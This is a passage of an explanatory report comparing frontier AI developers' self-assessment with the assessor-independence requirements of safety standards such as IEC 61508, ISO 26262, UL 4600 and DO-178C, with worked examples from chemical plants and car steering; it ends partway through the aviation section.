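# Developer self-assessment of frontier AI and the independence that safety standards require

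## Basic terms: testing, assessment and independence

Developer self-assessment is the practice in which the company that builds a system also judges whether the evidence shows it is safe enough. Most safety decisions about the most capable AI models take this form. The developer designs most of the tests, runs them, weighs the results and decides whether to release the model. Outsiders also take part, and a few gained much deeper access in 2026, but usually on terms the developer sets. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, trace this arrangement to developers' control of information. Developers hold the data, logs and model access that any serious test needs, so they largely control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays, what the public learns and how the results are read.

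*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier model or system as a general-purpose one that performs no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks, so a model can drop out of the category without changing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all build frontier models, and each has published a frontier framework, which is the developer's own policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, which safeguards those capabilities require and who decides. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier developers, internal teams typically assess what a model can do and then whether the safeguards are adequate, and outside assessment may complement their work.

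In older industries where a fault in a control system could kill people, engineering standards specify how independent the people who judge the safety evidence must be from those who built the system. They require more independence when the potential harm is greater. The most general of these standards, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electrical and electronic systems that perform safety functions. Its counterpart for cars, ISO 26262, also sets levels of independence, and in aviation the state approves the design.

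These standards sometimes let a company's own staff do the independent assessment. IEC 61508 distinguishes an independent person, an independent department and an independent organisation. The first two can be inside the company, and sometimes the third can too. Under IEC guidance reproduced by the automation manufacturer Omron, a company may be able to use its own unit as the "independent organization" if that unit has the skills and is separate from the main development team in its management and other resources. Other companies have to bring in an outside organisation even where the standard requires only an independent person. Intertek (2026), a company that sells such assessments, states the principle as "Independence is not fixed". A fair comparison with frontier AI therefore has to consider both whether outsiders took part and how independent a developer's internal reviewers are of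 the people who build and sell the model.

### Running a test, judging the evidence, deciding on release

Testing a model, judging whether it is safe, and deciding on that basis whether to launch it are three separate acts, and different people can perform each one. When a company announces that it tested a model before launch, many readers will take this to mean that somebody also found the model safe and that the launch depended on that finding.

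ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary for testing, inspection and certification, defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. For a language model, the characteristic might be the share of questions about handling viruses that it answers correctly. An evaluator is a person or body that runs tests.

The assessor is the person or body that then judges whether the result, together with everything else known about the system, supports the claim that it is safe enough. The assessor may or may not have run any tests. The result alone is not enough for this judgement, because a low score on the virus questions may mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that the evaluator failed to draw it out, and a high score does not show whether a novice could do harm with the answers. Deciding what is safe enough also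 involves a question of values that no measurement can answer. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the definitions volume of IEC 61508, defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk" and ties tolerable risk to what society currently accepts in a given context.

IEC 61508 calls the act of judging "functional safety assessment". Omron's *What Is Functional Safety Assessment?*, again reproducing IEC text, says that competent and adequately independent people should consider the activities and outputs of every phase of the system's life and judge how far these meet the standard's objectives. Guidance from the IET, a professional body for engineers, likewise lists gathering evidence and forming a judgement as separate tasks of an independent safety assessor. The evidence may come from checking whether a project followed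 its own plans, reading its documents and doing further analysis, so an assessor can complete an assessment without testing the product.

Release is a further act, separate from what ISO/IEC call the "decision", which is the conclusion that the evidence does or does not show that an object meets its requirements. Whoever decides whether to put the product on the market also considers revenue, competitors and the cost of delay. Brundage and colleagues see a structural conflict of interest here, because frontier developers pursue capability, speed and market position while also determining when their own systems are too risky to release. They mention pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead on time. If one company performs all three acts, outsiders have little means of telling whether the launch date influenced the judgement.

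### Verification, audit, certification and the three parties

Verification is narrower than assessment and means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. A verifier could confirm that a developer ran every test it lists without having a view on whether they were the right tests. Brundage and colleagues apply "assessment" to any activity that involves evaluation, verification or both, while functional safety engineers use it only for the judgement about safety. The engineers' sense is more useful when the issue is who makes that judgement.

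An audit is a systematic examination of a product, process or management system against requirements set beforehand. The auditor obtains relevant information, evaluates it objectively and determines how far the object meets those requirements. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, because a model can cause harm even if no customer ever uses it.

Certification, which comes at the end of such work, is a formal statement by a third party that an object meets specified requirements. ISO/IEC call it a declaration when the maker issues the statement about its own product. Both depend on the requirements existing. Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed set of audit criteria for frontier AI, so a certificate of safety for a frontier model would currently have no agreed meaning.

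The "third party" in that definition is one of three categories. An activity is first-party when the organisation that provides the object carries it out. It is second-party when the body that carries it out has a user's interest in the object, as a purchaser does. ISO/IEC also include organisations that represent users in this category, such as regulators who implement laws that protect consumers and the public. An activity is third-party when the body that carries it out is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object.

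An outside consultant who acts on a company's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work. A fee from the developer does not in itself turn a third party into a first party, because the party labels do not depend on who signed a contract with whom. Independence, which is freedom from another's control or authority, is also different from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. A reviewer who owns shares in the developer but takes orders from no one is independent and still has a stake in the outcome.

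This usage also differs from that of functional safety. A company's own safety unit is first-party however separate it is from the development team, yet IEC 61508 may accept it as an independent organisation. "Third-party" and "independent" are therefore not synonyms, and a claim that a review was either one means little without more detail.

### Seven questions to ask of any assessor

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation by whether evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing power and other infrastructure. Under this definition, evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time. Other writers put more weight on the evaluator's funding, appointment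 or contract. Seven questions cover most of these criteria.

1. Who manages the assessor? A building inspector who answers to the city can fail a staircase without worrying about what the builder will say at the next pay review. Inside a developer, the corresponding worry is a safety reviewer who reports to the executive in charge of the launch.

2. Who pays? A company pays the accountants who audit its books, and they know that it could hire another firm next year. Brundage and colleagues argue that payment must not depend on the result, and that this is still not enough, since an auditor may expect future work or access to depend on favourable findings. Other fields typically see a threat to independence once a single client supplies 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees. With so few frontier developers to serve, a specialist auditor could find it hard to stay below that.

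3. Who chose the assessor? Someone selling a house who also picks the surveyor can avoid the one with a reputation for finding damp. Choosing the moment can have the same effect. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that developers who commission reviews case by case may be readier to do so when they expect good news.

4. What may the assessor see? A hygiene inspector who may enter the dining room but not the kitchen learns little about the food. For a frontier model, access can mean no more than typing prompts and reading the answers, or it can extend to the model's internal workings, training processes, governance records and staff. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer with access close to an employee's, has the widest view.

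5. Who picks the methods? A driving examiner who has to follow a route drawn up by the learner may never see the difficult junction. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and their own criteria for success or failure, and not merely to validate the approach that the company selected.

6. Who controls publication? In some cities a restaurant must display its hygiene grade in the window whether the owner likes it or not. Outside reviewers of AI developers often work under a redaction right, the developer's contractual power to remove information from what they publish. Charnock and colleagues accept a narrow right of this kind for sensitive material, as long as the evaluator keeps editorial control and indicates whether the cuts affect the conclusions. They also describe a much stronger term, an exit clause, under which the developer could block the findings and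 the public would learn only the purpose and dates of the review.

7. Can the assessor stop a release? An American slaughterhouse may not process animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present. For frontier AI, Charnock and colleagues discuss routes by which evaluators could raise serious concerns with a senior employee, the board or a government body. Each route brings the problem to someone who may have the power to act, but the evaluator does not gain that power.

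Each of these questions depends on a different document, whether an employment contract, an invoice, an access agreement or a statute, so a reviewer can pass some and fail others. A company's internal auditor may see every record but depends on the company for both job and salary, and Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit alone not independent enough for credible assurance. By contrast, a university researcher who tests a public chatbot on a research grant can choose the methods and publish the results, but has only an ordinary user's access and no say over the model's release.

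Improving one answer can also worsen another. Deep access, for example, requires the developer's cooperation, and the developer can attach conditions. Charnock and colleagues favour embedded evaluators, but they warn that too much control by the developer over access, notes or records could undermine a review's independence, and that working closely with the developer's staff for a long time is itself a risk. The remedies they discuss include rotating evaluators and imposing a waiting period before an evaluator may take a job with the developer. Both have drawbacks in a field with few experts, because rotation loses knowledge of a company's systems and waiting periods make recruitment harder.

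Public bodies, too, may carry out only part of an evaluation. In 2025 Kenya's AI Safety Institute joined an international exercise to test AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with some autonomy. According to Adan and colleagues, its researchers wrote new test tasks about scams such as phishing and impersonation, prepared the Kiswahili version of the test data and helped to analyse the cybersecurity results. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and no document records Kenya running a model. Adan and colleagues note that this division of work does not show whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation by itself. They also found the reverse arrangement, in which the European Union's AI Office ran tests that others had designed. Neither body worked for a developer, but taking part did not give either of them control over the whole evaluation.

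The weight of each of the seven answers depends on the purpose of the assessment, and the answers do not add up to a score. An assessor with almost no access has little to judge, even if it has no financial conflict of interest. Full access without permission to publish lets an assessor help the developer but not reassure anyone else. For frontier models, it is still unsettled which of the seven conditions independence would require, how strictly they must hold, and whether the demands should rise with the danger, as they do in the older standards. Governments have meanwhile built their own testing institutes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) has ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. It is also unsettled whether such institutes supply the independence that frontier models need,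 since being employed by a government settles only part of that question.

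## IEC 61508: independence graded by consequence and integrity level

IEC first published IEC 61508 in 1998, after programmable controllers had begun to replace hardwired relays in industrial plants. In *Functional Safety*, a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Lundteigen (2026) recalls that many engineers doubted that these controllers were fit for safety work. Software faults could stay hidden for years, and later changes could introduce new ones. The standard sets out a method for managing these risks from first concept to dismantling. IEC also intended it as a basis for industry-specific standards, such as IEC 61511 for chemical works and other process plants.

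The method applies to safety functions, which are specific protective actions such as closing a valve when the pressure in a vessel rises too far. Each function receives a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, and higher levels require greater reliability. Lundteigen compares the SIL to the weight of snow that a roof must bear, which depends on where in Norway the house stands. For a function that acts only in an emergency, SIL 3 means an average probability of dangerous failure between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 each time it is needed.

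Calculation can support the target figure for random hardware faults, but it works much less well for systematic failures, which come from mistakes such as a wrong specification or a programming error. According to IEC (2010), the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". The standard instead lets a company claim the target if it has met all the requirements for avoiding and controlling such mistakes. Clause 8 of Part 1 deals with who must judge whether the company has met them.

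### What clause 8 asks of an assessor

In IEC's (1997) draft for the first edition, the clause calls for one or more people to be appointed to judge the safety achieved, but it does not specify who appoints them. The 2010 edition requires the organisation responsible for a system to name someone to coordinate the assessments, so the company under review can choose the assessor. For process plants, *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), guidance from a British industry body called the 61508 Association, makes the plant's owner or operator responsible for having assessments done.

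Assessors may speak to everyone involved in any phase of the work and see all relevant information, hardware and software. They also assess the tools the engineers used, such as compilers, because a faulty tool can introduce an error into a sound design. They may assess after each phase or after several phases, but at least one assessment must take place before the hazard is present.

The assessors must also be competent. An annex to the 1997 draft lists knowledge of the application, the technology, safety engineering and the law, and calls for stricter checks on competence when the consequences are more severe, the SIL is higher or the design is newer. The 61508 Association says assessors also need auditing skills and enough breadth to notice what is missing, because the most serious faults tend to be in areas that a project has not addressed.

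Before an assessment starts, the assessors and the managers responsible for the phases under review must both approve a plan covering its scope, resources and expected outputs, and the assessors' competence and independence. The managers can therefore influence the terms of their own assessment, although the assessors can refuse a plan that is too narrow.

At the end of an assessment, the assessors recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. Clause 8 does not give them the power to keep a plant shut, but a rejection still has consequences. A company claiming conformity must show that it has met every relevant requirement, and the next assessment must cover what the company did about the earlier recommendations. Guidance on IEC 61511, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2008), adds that the independent member of the team should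 be senior enough for people on the project to take their concerns seriously. Of the seven questions to ask of any assessor, clause 8 deals most fully with what the assessor may see and, through its levels of independence, who manages them. It has no rule on who pays the assessor or whether the public sees the report.

### The levels of independence and the two tables

Part 4 of the standard contains the definitions. In the wording of IEC (1997):

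- An independent person is separate and distinct from the activities of the phase under assessment and has no direct responsibility for them.
- An independent department is separate and distinct from the departments responsible for those activities.
- An independent organisation is separate and distinct, "by management and other resources", from the organisations responsible for them.

These definitions each apply to a particular phase of work, so an engineer who helped analyse the hazards could still count as an independent person for the software phase. Only the definition of an independent organisation mentions management, so on a literal reading an independent person can work beside the designer and report to the same manager.

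IEC published two tables of minimum independence in 1998 and kept both in the 2010 edition. One grades independence by the harm that would follow if the safety system failed when needed. This table applies to most of the system's life, including hazard analysis, planning, installation, operation and modification.

| Typical consequence of failure | Independent person | Independent department | Independent organisation |
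|---|---|---|---|
| A: minor injury | Minimum | Optional | Optional |
| B: serious permanent injury, or one death | Minimum if the system is familiar and simple | Minimum if it is novel or complex | Optional |
| C: several deaths | Insufficient | Minimum if the system is familiar and simple | Minimum if it is novel or complex |
| D: very many deaths | Insufficient | Insufficient | Minimum |

The other table grades independence by SIL and applies while engineers design and build the electronic system and its software. If the system performs several safety functions, the highest SIL among them determines the required level of independence.

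| Highest SIL in the system | Independent person | Independent department | Independent organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Minimum | Optional | Optional |
| SIL 2 | Minimum if the system is familiar and simple | Minimum if it is novel or complex | Optional |
| SIL 3 | Insufficient | Minimum if the system is familiar and simple | Minimum if it is novel or complex |
| SIL 4 | Insufficient | Insufficient | Minimum |

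The consequence and SIL scales follow the same pattern but measure different things. Consequence measures how many people could die, while the SIL reflects how much the plant relies on one function to prevent those deaths. A shutdown function that guards against a disaster may need only SIL 2 if relief valves and other protections provide much of the risk reduction. The hazard analysis could then require assessment by an independent organisation, while an independent person or department could assess the design.

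The table's entries became more binding between the 1997 draft and the 2010 edition. In the draft, the minimum level of independence was "highly recommended", and a company could go below it, even at SIL 4, if it recorded its reasons. Yokogawa, which makes control systems and also sells assessments, reproduces the 2010 table by SIL on its page *Functional Safety Assessments*, with the labels "minimum required" and "insufficient". Yokogawa takes this to mean that only an independent organisation can assess a SIL 4 function.

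The tables are also defaults that an industry-specific standard may replace. The Indian edition of the IEC 61511 guidance has no such table in its advice on assessment, which calls for "appropriate" independence and a senior person from outside the project team.

### Choosing between two levels

In the middle rows of both tables, either of two levels may be the minimum, depending on the system. Only one of them applies in any given case. If the lower level applies, the higher one is no longer a requirement, and if the higher level applies, the lower one counts as insufficient. The 1997 draft lists five factors that favour the higher level:

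- little previous experience with a similar design
- greater complexity
- greater novelty of design
- greater novelty of technology
- less standardised design features.

Each of these factors makes past experience a poorer guide to how the system might fail. Its developers are then more likely to share a mistaken assumption that nobody has yet corrected, which is a good reason to have someone more independent assess the system.

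However, IEC assigns no weights or thresholds to the factors. Where no industry standard specifies the level of independence, a company should record why it chose one level over the other, but it may be judging the novelty of its own design. Yokogawa advises the higher level at both SIL 2 and SIL 3, which is more cautious but also brings more work to firms like Yokogawa. The factors have no effect at the ends of the scale; a SIL 1 function, for example, needs only an independent person, however new its technology is.

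### When a company's own unit counts as an independent organisation

Even the highest level of independence does not always require an outside firm. A note to clause 8, reproduced in Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required*, makes an exception for a skilled internal unit with separate management and resources. The guidance on IEC 61511 repeats the note almost word for word for process plants.

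Reporting lines inside a company always meet somewhere, at the chief executive if not before, and IEC does not specify how high that point must be. The note also does not address whether a shared budget or a bonus tied to the launch date would undo the separation. Whether an AI developer's internal safety team would satisfy the note depends on these same details.

In Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026), the consultant James Lynskey reads the standard more strictly, writing that for higher SILs it increasingly expects assessment independent of the development organisation itself. He also offers Intertek's services for SIL 3 and above. The note supports a more permissive reading, provided that the internal unit is separate. Lundteigen reports that an external firm often does the assessment anyway.

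### A worked example: a SIL 3 emergency shutdown

Suppose a chemical plant needs a function that closes a valve within 5 seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 100 bar. (The function is an example from the IEC 61511 guidance.) The owner's hazard study finds that a rupture could kill several workers and assigns the function SIL 3. Both tables then call for an independent department or an independent organisation. The engineers have never used this type of controller, and the design is complex, so the owner chooses the higher level of independence and hires an outside firm.

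The assessor first visits before detailed design begins, traces the hazard through the choice of SIL to the written safety requirements, and asks for the basis of the 5-second figure. If the pressure can reach a dangerous level in 4 seconds, a valve that meets the specification will still be too slow. The 61508 Association attributes almost half of serious past incidents to specification errors, and lists the required speed of response among the details that designers often fail to specify.

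A second assessment comes after the design. The assessor looks for evidence that the engineers followed the requirements and used the methods they had planned. The assessor might ask, for example, whether a single fault could disable all the pressure sensors at once.

After installation, the plant's engineers simulate a pressure of 100 bar and time the valve, which closes in 4 seconds. In frontier AI, these engineers would be called evaluators. Their test is part of validation, which checks the finished system against its specification. The assessor does not have to repeat the test, but does examine the record and may ask whether anyone has changed the software since.

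The last assessment before start-up runs much like an audit. The assessor prepares a checklist and holds an opening meeting, and a member of the project team collects the evidence for each item. The assessor then reviews the evidence against the standard clause by clause, discusses anything unclear with the team and writes a report. Lundteigen estimates that one or two people spend a few days preparing and one or two days on site. In that time they can only spot-check the main documents.

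In this case the valve passes, but some operators have not yet had their training, which IEC 61511 requires before the hazard is present, so the assessor recommends qualified acceptance. Once the owner has trained the operators and sent the records, the assessor signs a statement of compliance, which covers the judgement about safety. The plant manager separately signs the order to let the chemicals in. The owner remains legally and practically responsible for the plant. Further assessments follow after a period of operation and after any modification.

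### Whether companies follow the rules

The text of a standard is good evidence of what a company must do to claim conformity, but it does not show whether companies comply or whether plants with more independent assessors have fewer accidents. Reports from people who work with the standard suggest that compliance is uneven. Lynskey found on a training course that most participants knew they had to carry out assessments, but the independence rules remained "widely misunderstood". Lynskey writes that many companies discover the problem late in a project, when the assessors are already part of the delivery team and the reporting lines are hard to change.

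The 61508 Association reports that plant operators quite often plan a single assessment just before start-up. That can satisfy the rule that an assessment must come before the hazard, but the assessor then finds any design faults when they are most expensive to correct. Neither the Association nor Intertek gives figures, and Intertek gains business when companies worry about independence. Their accounts show that companies can misapply even a clear table, but not how often they do.

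### Railways and the third edition

Railway signalling has its own European standards, chiefly EN 50126, EN 50128 and EN 50129, which also use SILs. Railway projects commonly appoint an independent safety assessor to examine the safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe enough. The 2003 edition of EN 50129 let this assessor belong to the supplier or the customer if the safety authority agreed, but the assessor then had to be totally independent of the project team and report directly to the authority. The note in IEC 61508 does not require an in-house assessor to report to anyone outside the company.

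IEC is about to replace the 2010 edition, and the tables will change at least in form. In the draft that IEC put to a vote between February and May 2025, the list of contents no longer includes the two tables by consequence and SIL. A new mandatory annex has three tables of minimum independence, one for verification, one for validation, and one for audit and assessment together. This extends the independence requirements to more of the work, since the first edition left the independence of verification largely to each industry's standards. IEC lists the new requirements among the main revisions, along with more detailed rules on competence and a clarification of how the standard's scope treats artificial intelligence. It does not list a higher or lower minimum for any SIL. Voting on the final text closed on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early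 2027 as the expected publication date.

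## ISO 26262: independence graded for each safety review in car development

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to the electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published it in 2011. IEC 61508 grades the independence of one kind of check, the functional safety assessment. Part 2 of the current edition of ISO 26262, which covers the management of functional safety, requires three kinds of check and grades the independence of each separately (ISO, 2018).

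The grade usually depends on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D. Becker, Brewer and colleagues explain in *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems* that analysts derive the level from three ratings: how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and how well the driver could still avoid the harm. Only the worst rating on all three gives ASIL D, and each step down on any of them lowers the result by one letter. Below ASIL A, the company needs only its normal quality management (QM).

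### What each check examines

ISO calls the three checks "confirmation measures". They supplement the ordinary verification of requirements, designs and code, which project members typically do for each other.

A confirmation review covers one important document, such as the hazard analysis, safety plan or safety case. The reviewer checks whether it is correct, complete and consistent, and whether it meets ISO's requirements for that document.

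In a functional safety audit, the auditor checks whether the team followed the safety plan and the processes in the standard. *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry association ZVEI, gives the example of an auditor from the quality department who has specific training in functional safety.

In the functional safety assessment, an assessor judges whether the system is safe. The assessor considers the documents, the processes and the safety measures themselves, and usually relies on the results of the reviews and the audit. *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, a Chinese explainer for engineers, points out that reviews and audits establish only whether a team developed its safety measures the way ISO requires. The assessor also has to notice faults that could remain even if the team followed every step, such as a monitor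 that reacts too slowly.

A company may combine the three on a simple project. It must plan the assessment by the start of system-level development, carry it out as development proceeds and finish it before releasing the product for production. A single inspection just before launch, which the 61508 Association often sees at process plants, would not meet these requirements.

### The levels I0 to I3

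ISO defines independence in relation to whoever produced the work under review:

- **I0:** the company should carry out the check but does not have to. If it does, the person who checks must be someone other than the person who created the work.
- **I1:** the company must carry out the check, and again a different person must do it.
- **I2:** the person who checks must be independent of the team that created the work, which means reporting to a different direct superior.
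- **I3:** the person who checks must be independent of the department that created the work in management, resources and release authority.

I1 is close to the "independent person" of IEC 61508, while I2 rules out a shared boss, which IEC's definition allows. Under I3, the reviewer should be independent of the department that did the work in management, resources and the authority to approve a release. This is close to IEC's independent organisation, which is also separate in management and resources, but IEC's definition does not mention release authority.

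Part 2 sets these minimum levels for the hazard analysis review, the audit and the assessment:

| Confirmation measure | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the hazard analysis | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 |
| Functional safety audit | No requirement | I0 | I2 | I3 |
| Functional safety assessment | No requirement | I0 | I2 | I3 |

The audit and the assessment are therefore required only at ASIL C and above. A company that wants to depart from a requirement needs a written rationale, and ISO requires someone to evaluate that rationale.

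The hazard analysis review needs I3 at every level because the company assigns the ASIL during the hazard analysis. An engineer who rates a hazard too low also lowers the independence required for every later check on it, and a hazard rated QM is exempt from most of those checks. The reviewer therefore has to examine the QM ratings too. IEC 61508 is less strict because it sets the independence of whoever assesses the hazard analysis by the expected consequences, which that same analysis estimates. The problem arises in any graded scheme, including one for AI, if the developer rates the danger of its own model and that rating determines how much scrutiny follows.

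### A worked example: an ASIL D steering function

Suppose a carmaker develops its own electric power steering, in which a motor adds to the driver's effort. In one malfunction that Becker and colleagues analyse, a sensor measures the driver's torque in the wrong direction, so the motor pushes right when the driver steers left. They do not publish ASILs for steering, but JTEKT, which makes these systems, considers ASIL D necessary for them.

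The carmaker's steering department has two teams, one for the motor control and one for the steering column. Each has its own leader, and both leaders report to the head of steering. The company also has a central safety office, which reports to the head of quality, has its own budget and does not need the head of steering's permission to release anything. The motor control team writes all the documents.

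| Work to be checked | Minimum level at ASIL D | Engineer from the column team | Central safety office or outside firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | I3 | No | Yes |
| Safety plan | I3 | No | Yes |
| Functional and technical safety concepts | I3 | No | Yes |
| Safety analyses | I3 | No | Yes |
| Integration and test strategy | I2 | Yes | Yes |
| Safety validation specification | I2 | Yes | Yes |
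| Safety case | I3 | No | Yes |
| Functional safety audit | I3 | No | Yes |
| Functional safety assessment | I3 | No | Yes |

Another member of the motor control team is not allowed to carry out any of these checks, but may do ordinary verification, such as reviewing a colleague's code.

Suppose the author of the hazard analysis assumes that most drivers could hold the car in its lane against the motor. In ISO's guidance, the middle controllability rating corresponds to 90 to 99 percent of drivers avoiding harm, and the worst rating to fewer than 90 percent. The middle rating would lower the function to ASIL C, so an engineer from the column team could do the audit and the assessment. The reviewer from the central safety office asks for the evidence, finds that the only test drivers were professionals, and sends the analysis back.

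Later, the auditor looks for records that the team held the reviews in its safety plan. The assessor has the harder task of judging the team's proposal to compare two torque sensors and switch the motor off if they disagree. Switching it off causes a sudden loss of steering assistance, which Becker and colleagues also list as a hazard. The assessor must decide whether the motor switches off quickly enough to prevent the swerve and whether the driver can cope with the heavier steering afterwards.

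The assessor then recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. After a rejection, the company must correct the problems and repeat the assessment to claim compliance. Release for production is a separate decision with its own requirements, and the assessor does not make it.

### I3 inside the company

Everyone who checked the steering in this example could have been an employee. ISO defines I3 by separation from a department, so a company does not need an outside firm even at ASIL D. The Chinese explainer also describes I3 as requiring someone from a different department or organisation.

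Like IEC, ISO does not specify how far up the company the separation must extend, so the heads of steering and quality may both report to the same executive. The company also appoints the assessor, pays the assessor's salary and has no duty to publish the report. I3 does exclude some arrangements that could look independent, such as a safety team whose budget comes from the department it reviews. A safety team inside an AI developer would also fail I3 if the executive who approves launches manages the team.

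Assessors' qualifications are another weak point. ZVEI found in 2020 that nobody had established a qualification scheme for assessors, and that carmakers neither required nor expected assessment companies to be accredited. The industry relied on experience and reputation.

### Contracts between carmakers and suppliers

Companies follow ISO 26262, which is not a law, largely because most contracts for automotive electronics explicitly require it. Another reason is liability. According to ZVEI, German law makes a carmaker pay for damage if it cannot prove that it developed the product according to the state of the art, and ISO 26262 is usually the minimum for that. Only a judge could decide, after an accident, whether compliance had been necessary, so ZVEI advises companies to assume that it is.

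A modern driver assistance system may combine a camera, a radar, brakes and an engine controller from several suppliers, none of which sees the whole system. The carmaker and each supplier therefore sign a Development Interface Agreement. According to *Integration of Development Interface Agreement, Supplier Safety Assessment and Safety Management* (Frese, Hatebur and colleagues, 2018), this agreement settles who is responsible for each document, when the other side receives it, and whether the review will be a spot check, a full technical review or an approval. It also settles whether the supplier hands a document over or only shows it on site, so the companies partly negotiate what an assessor may see.

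Frese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Ford, describe an assessment based on the 2011 edition. The carmaker appoints a team to assess the supplier, which must give the team access to the relevant information and tools. They recommend that the team concentrate on engineering documents rather than process descriptions or presentations. The team would compare each of the carmaker's technical safety requirements with the supplier's version of it, then spot-check the more detailed levels. Ford had tried the approach successfully in pilot projects, but the paper has no figures on how many faults it caught.

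In the ISO/IEC vocabulary this is second-party assessment, because the carmaker is the supplier's customer. The supplier does not choose its assessor, and the carmaker has a strong reason to find faults that it may later have to pay for, but it also has its own launch date to protect. The carmaker's own customers have no comparable power over it, because a car buyer cannot send a team to inspect the safety case.

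### Type approval in Europe, self-certification in the United States

In Europe, the state partly fills that gap. Under Regulation (EU) 2018/858, a carmaker must get a national authority's approval for each new type of vehicle before selling it. The authority designates technical services, such as the German TÜV companies, to carry out or supervise the tests. The authority makes the final decision, but the manufacturer usually chooses among the designated services and pays the fees, so the answer to two of the seven independence questions is still the company. For a limited list of requirements, a manufacturer's in-house unit can even act as the technical service, if it is separate from design and production.

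ZVEI notes that approval does not depend on ISO 26262, but there is some overlap. UN Regulation No. 79, which covers steering, requires the manufacturer to explain the safety concept of a complex electronic steering system and to show how the system behaves when parts of it fail. The authority or its technical service can simulate a fault and check the reaction. Somebody outside the company would therefore examine part of the safety argument for the steering in the worked example, even if employees had carried out every ISO 26262 check.

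The United States has no such approval before sale. Under a 1966 law, the manufacturer certifies that each vehicle meets federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test cars once they are on the market and investigate complaints. When a vehicle clearly has a safety defect, either NHTSA or the manufacturer can start a recall, and the manufacturer must then file a report on the defect.

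Ford filed a defect report on 27 May 2014 about the electric power steering in some Ford Escape and Mercury Mariner cars from model years 2008 to 2011. NHTSA later rejected a petition for a hearing on whether Ford had met its obligation to remedy the defect. The case illustrates that, under self-certification, the first decision by someone outside the company can come after cars have been on the road for years. It does not show whether a European authority would have found the fault, or whether ISO 26262 works, because the standard came out only in 2011.

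### UL 4600 and automated vehicles

ISO 26262 deals with harm from malfunctions, but an automated car can also injure someone when every component works as its engineers intended, for example if its software fails to recognise a pedestrian. The ASIL method is also hard to apply to such cars, because one of its three ratings measures what the driver can do and there may be no driver.

The American standards body Underwriters Laboratories published UL 4600 for this kind of vehicle in 2020. It developed the standard with Philip Koopman, a safety engineer then at the company Edge Case Research. According to its *Intent and key principles*, the standard prescribes the topics that a safety case must address, including risk analysis, testing, data integrity and the absence of a human operator who could step in. It does not set pass or fail criteria or an acceptable level of risk. The assessor must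 therefore judge whether the company's argument holds, which makes the assessor's independence more important.

To conform, a company must audit itself and obtain an independent assessment. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that the assessor may be an employee, although Koopman encourages companies to use an outside body such as TÜV or Intertek.

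Koopman and three co-authors set out the approach behind UL 4600 in *A Safety Standard Approach for Fully Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). They argued that the approach must include external assessment to capture lessons learned and ensure transparency. The first reason is persuasive for a new technology with little accident history. An outside assessor who works for several companies can recognise a mistake that another developer has already made and that an in-house assessor may not have seen.

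The published standard does less for transparency. A company that conforms receives no special certificate and need not announce its conformity. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that the process ends with the assessor's approval, and that only those present learn of it.

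## Aviation certification: independent verification and approval by the state

Engineers who develop airliner software must verify one another's work within the company, under rules that become stricter as the possible harm increases. The aviation authority then decides whether the design complies with the law, and the aircraft may not carry passengers until the authority has approved it. This authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Neither agency can examine everything itself, so both rely heavily on the manufacturers' own employees.

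### Verification inside the company

Most of the rules for software are in DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* accepts DO-178C as a way to comply with the law. The FAA also accepts it but lets companies propose other methods.

Analysts work out what could happen to the aircraft if the software failed. The worst outcome determines the design assurance level, from A to E, and the level determines how many of DO-178C's objectives apply. Each objective is a result that the company must demonstrate, for example that the source code matches the detailed design. The company must satisfy some objectives "with independence", which for verification means that someone other than the item's author checks it.

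| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to some people on board, or a crew barely able to cope | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a much smaller safety margin or a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: for example, a routine change of flight plan | 26 | 2 |
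| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

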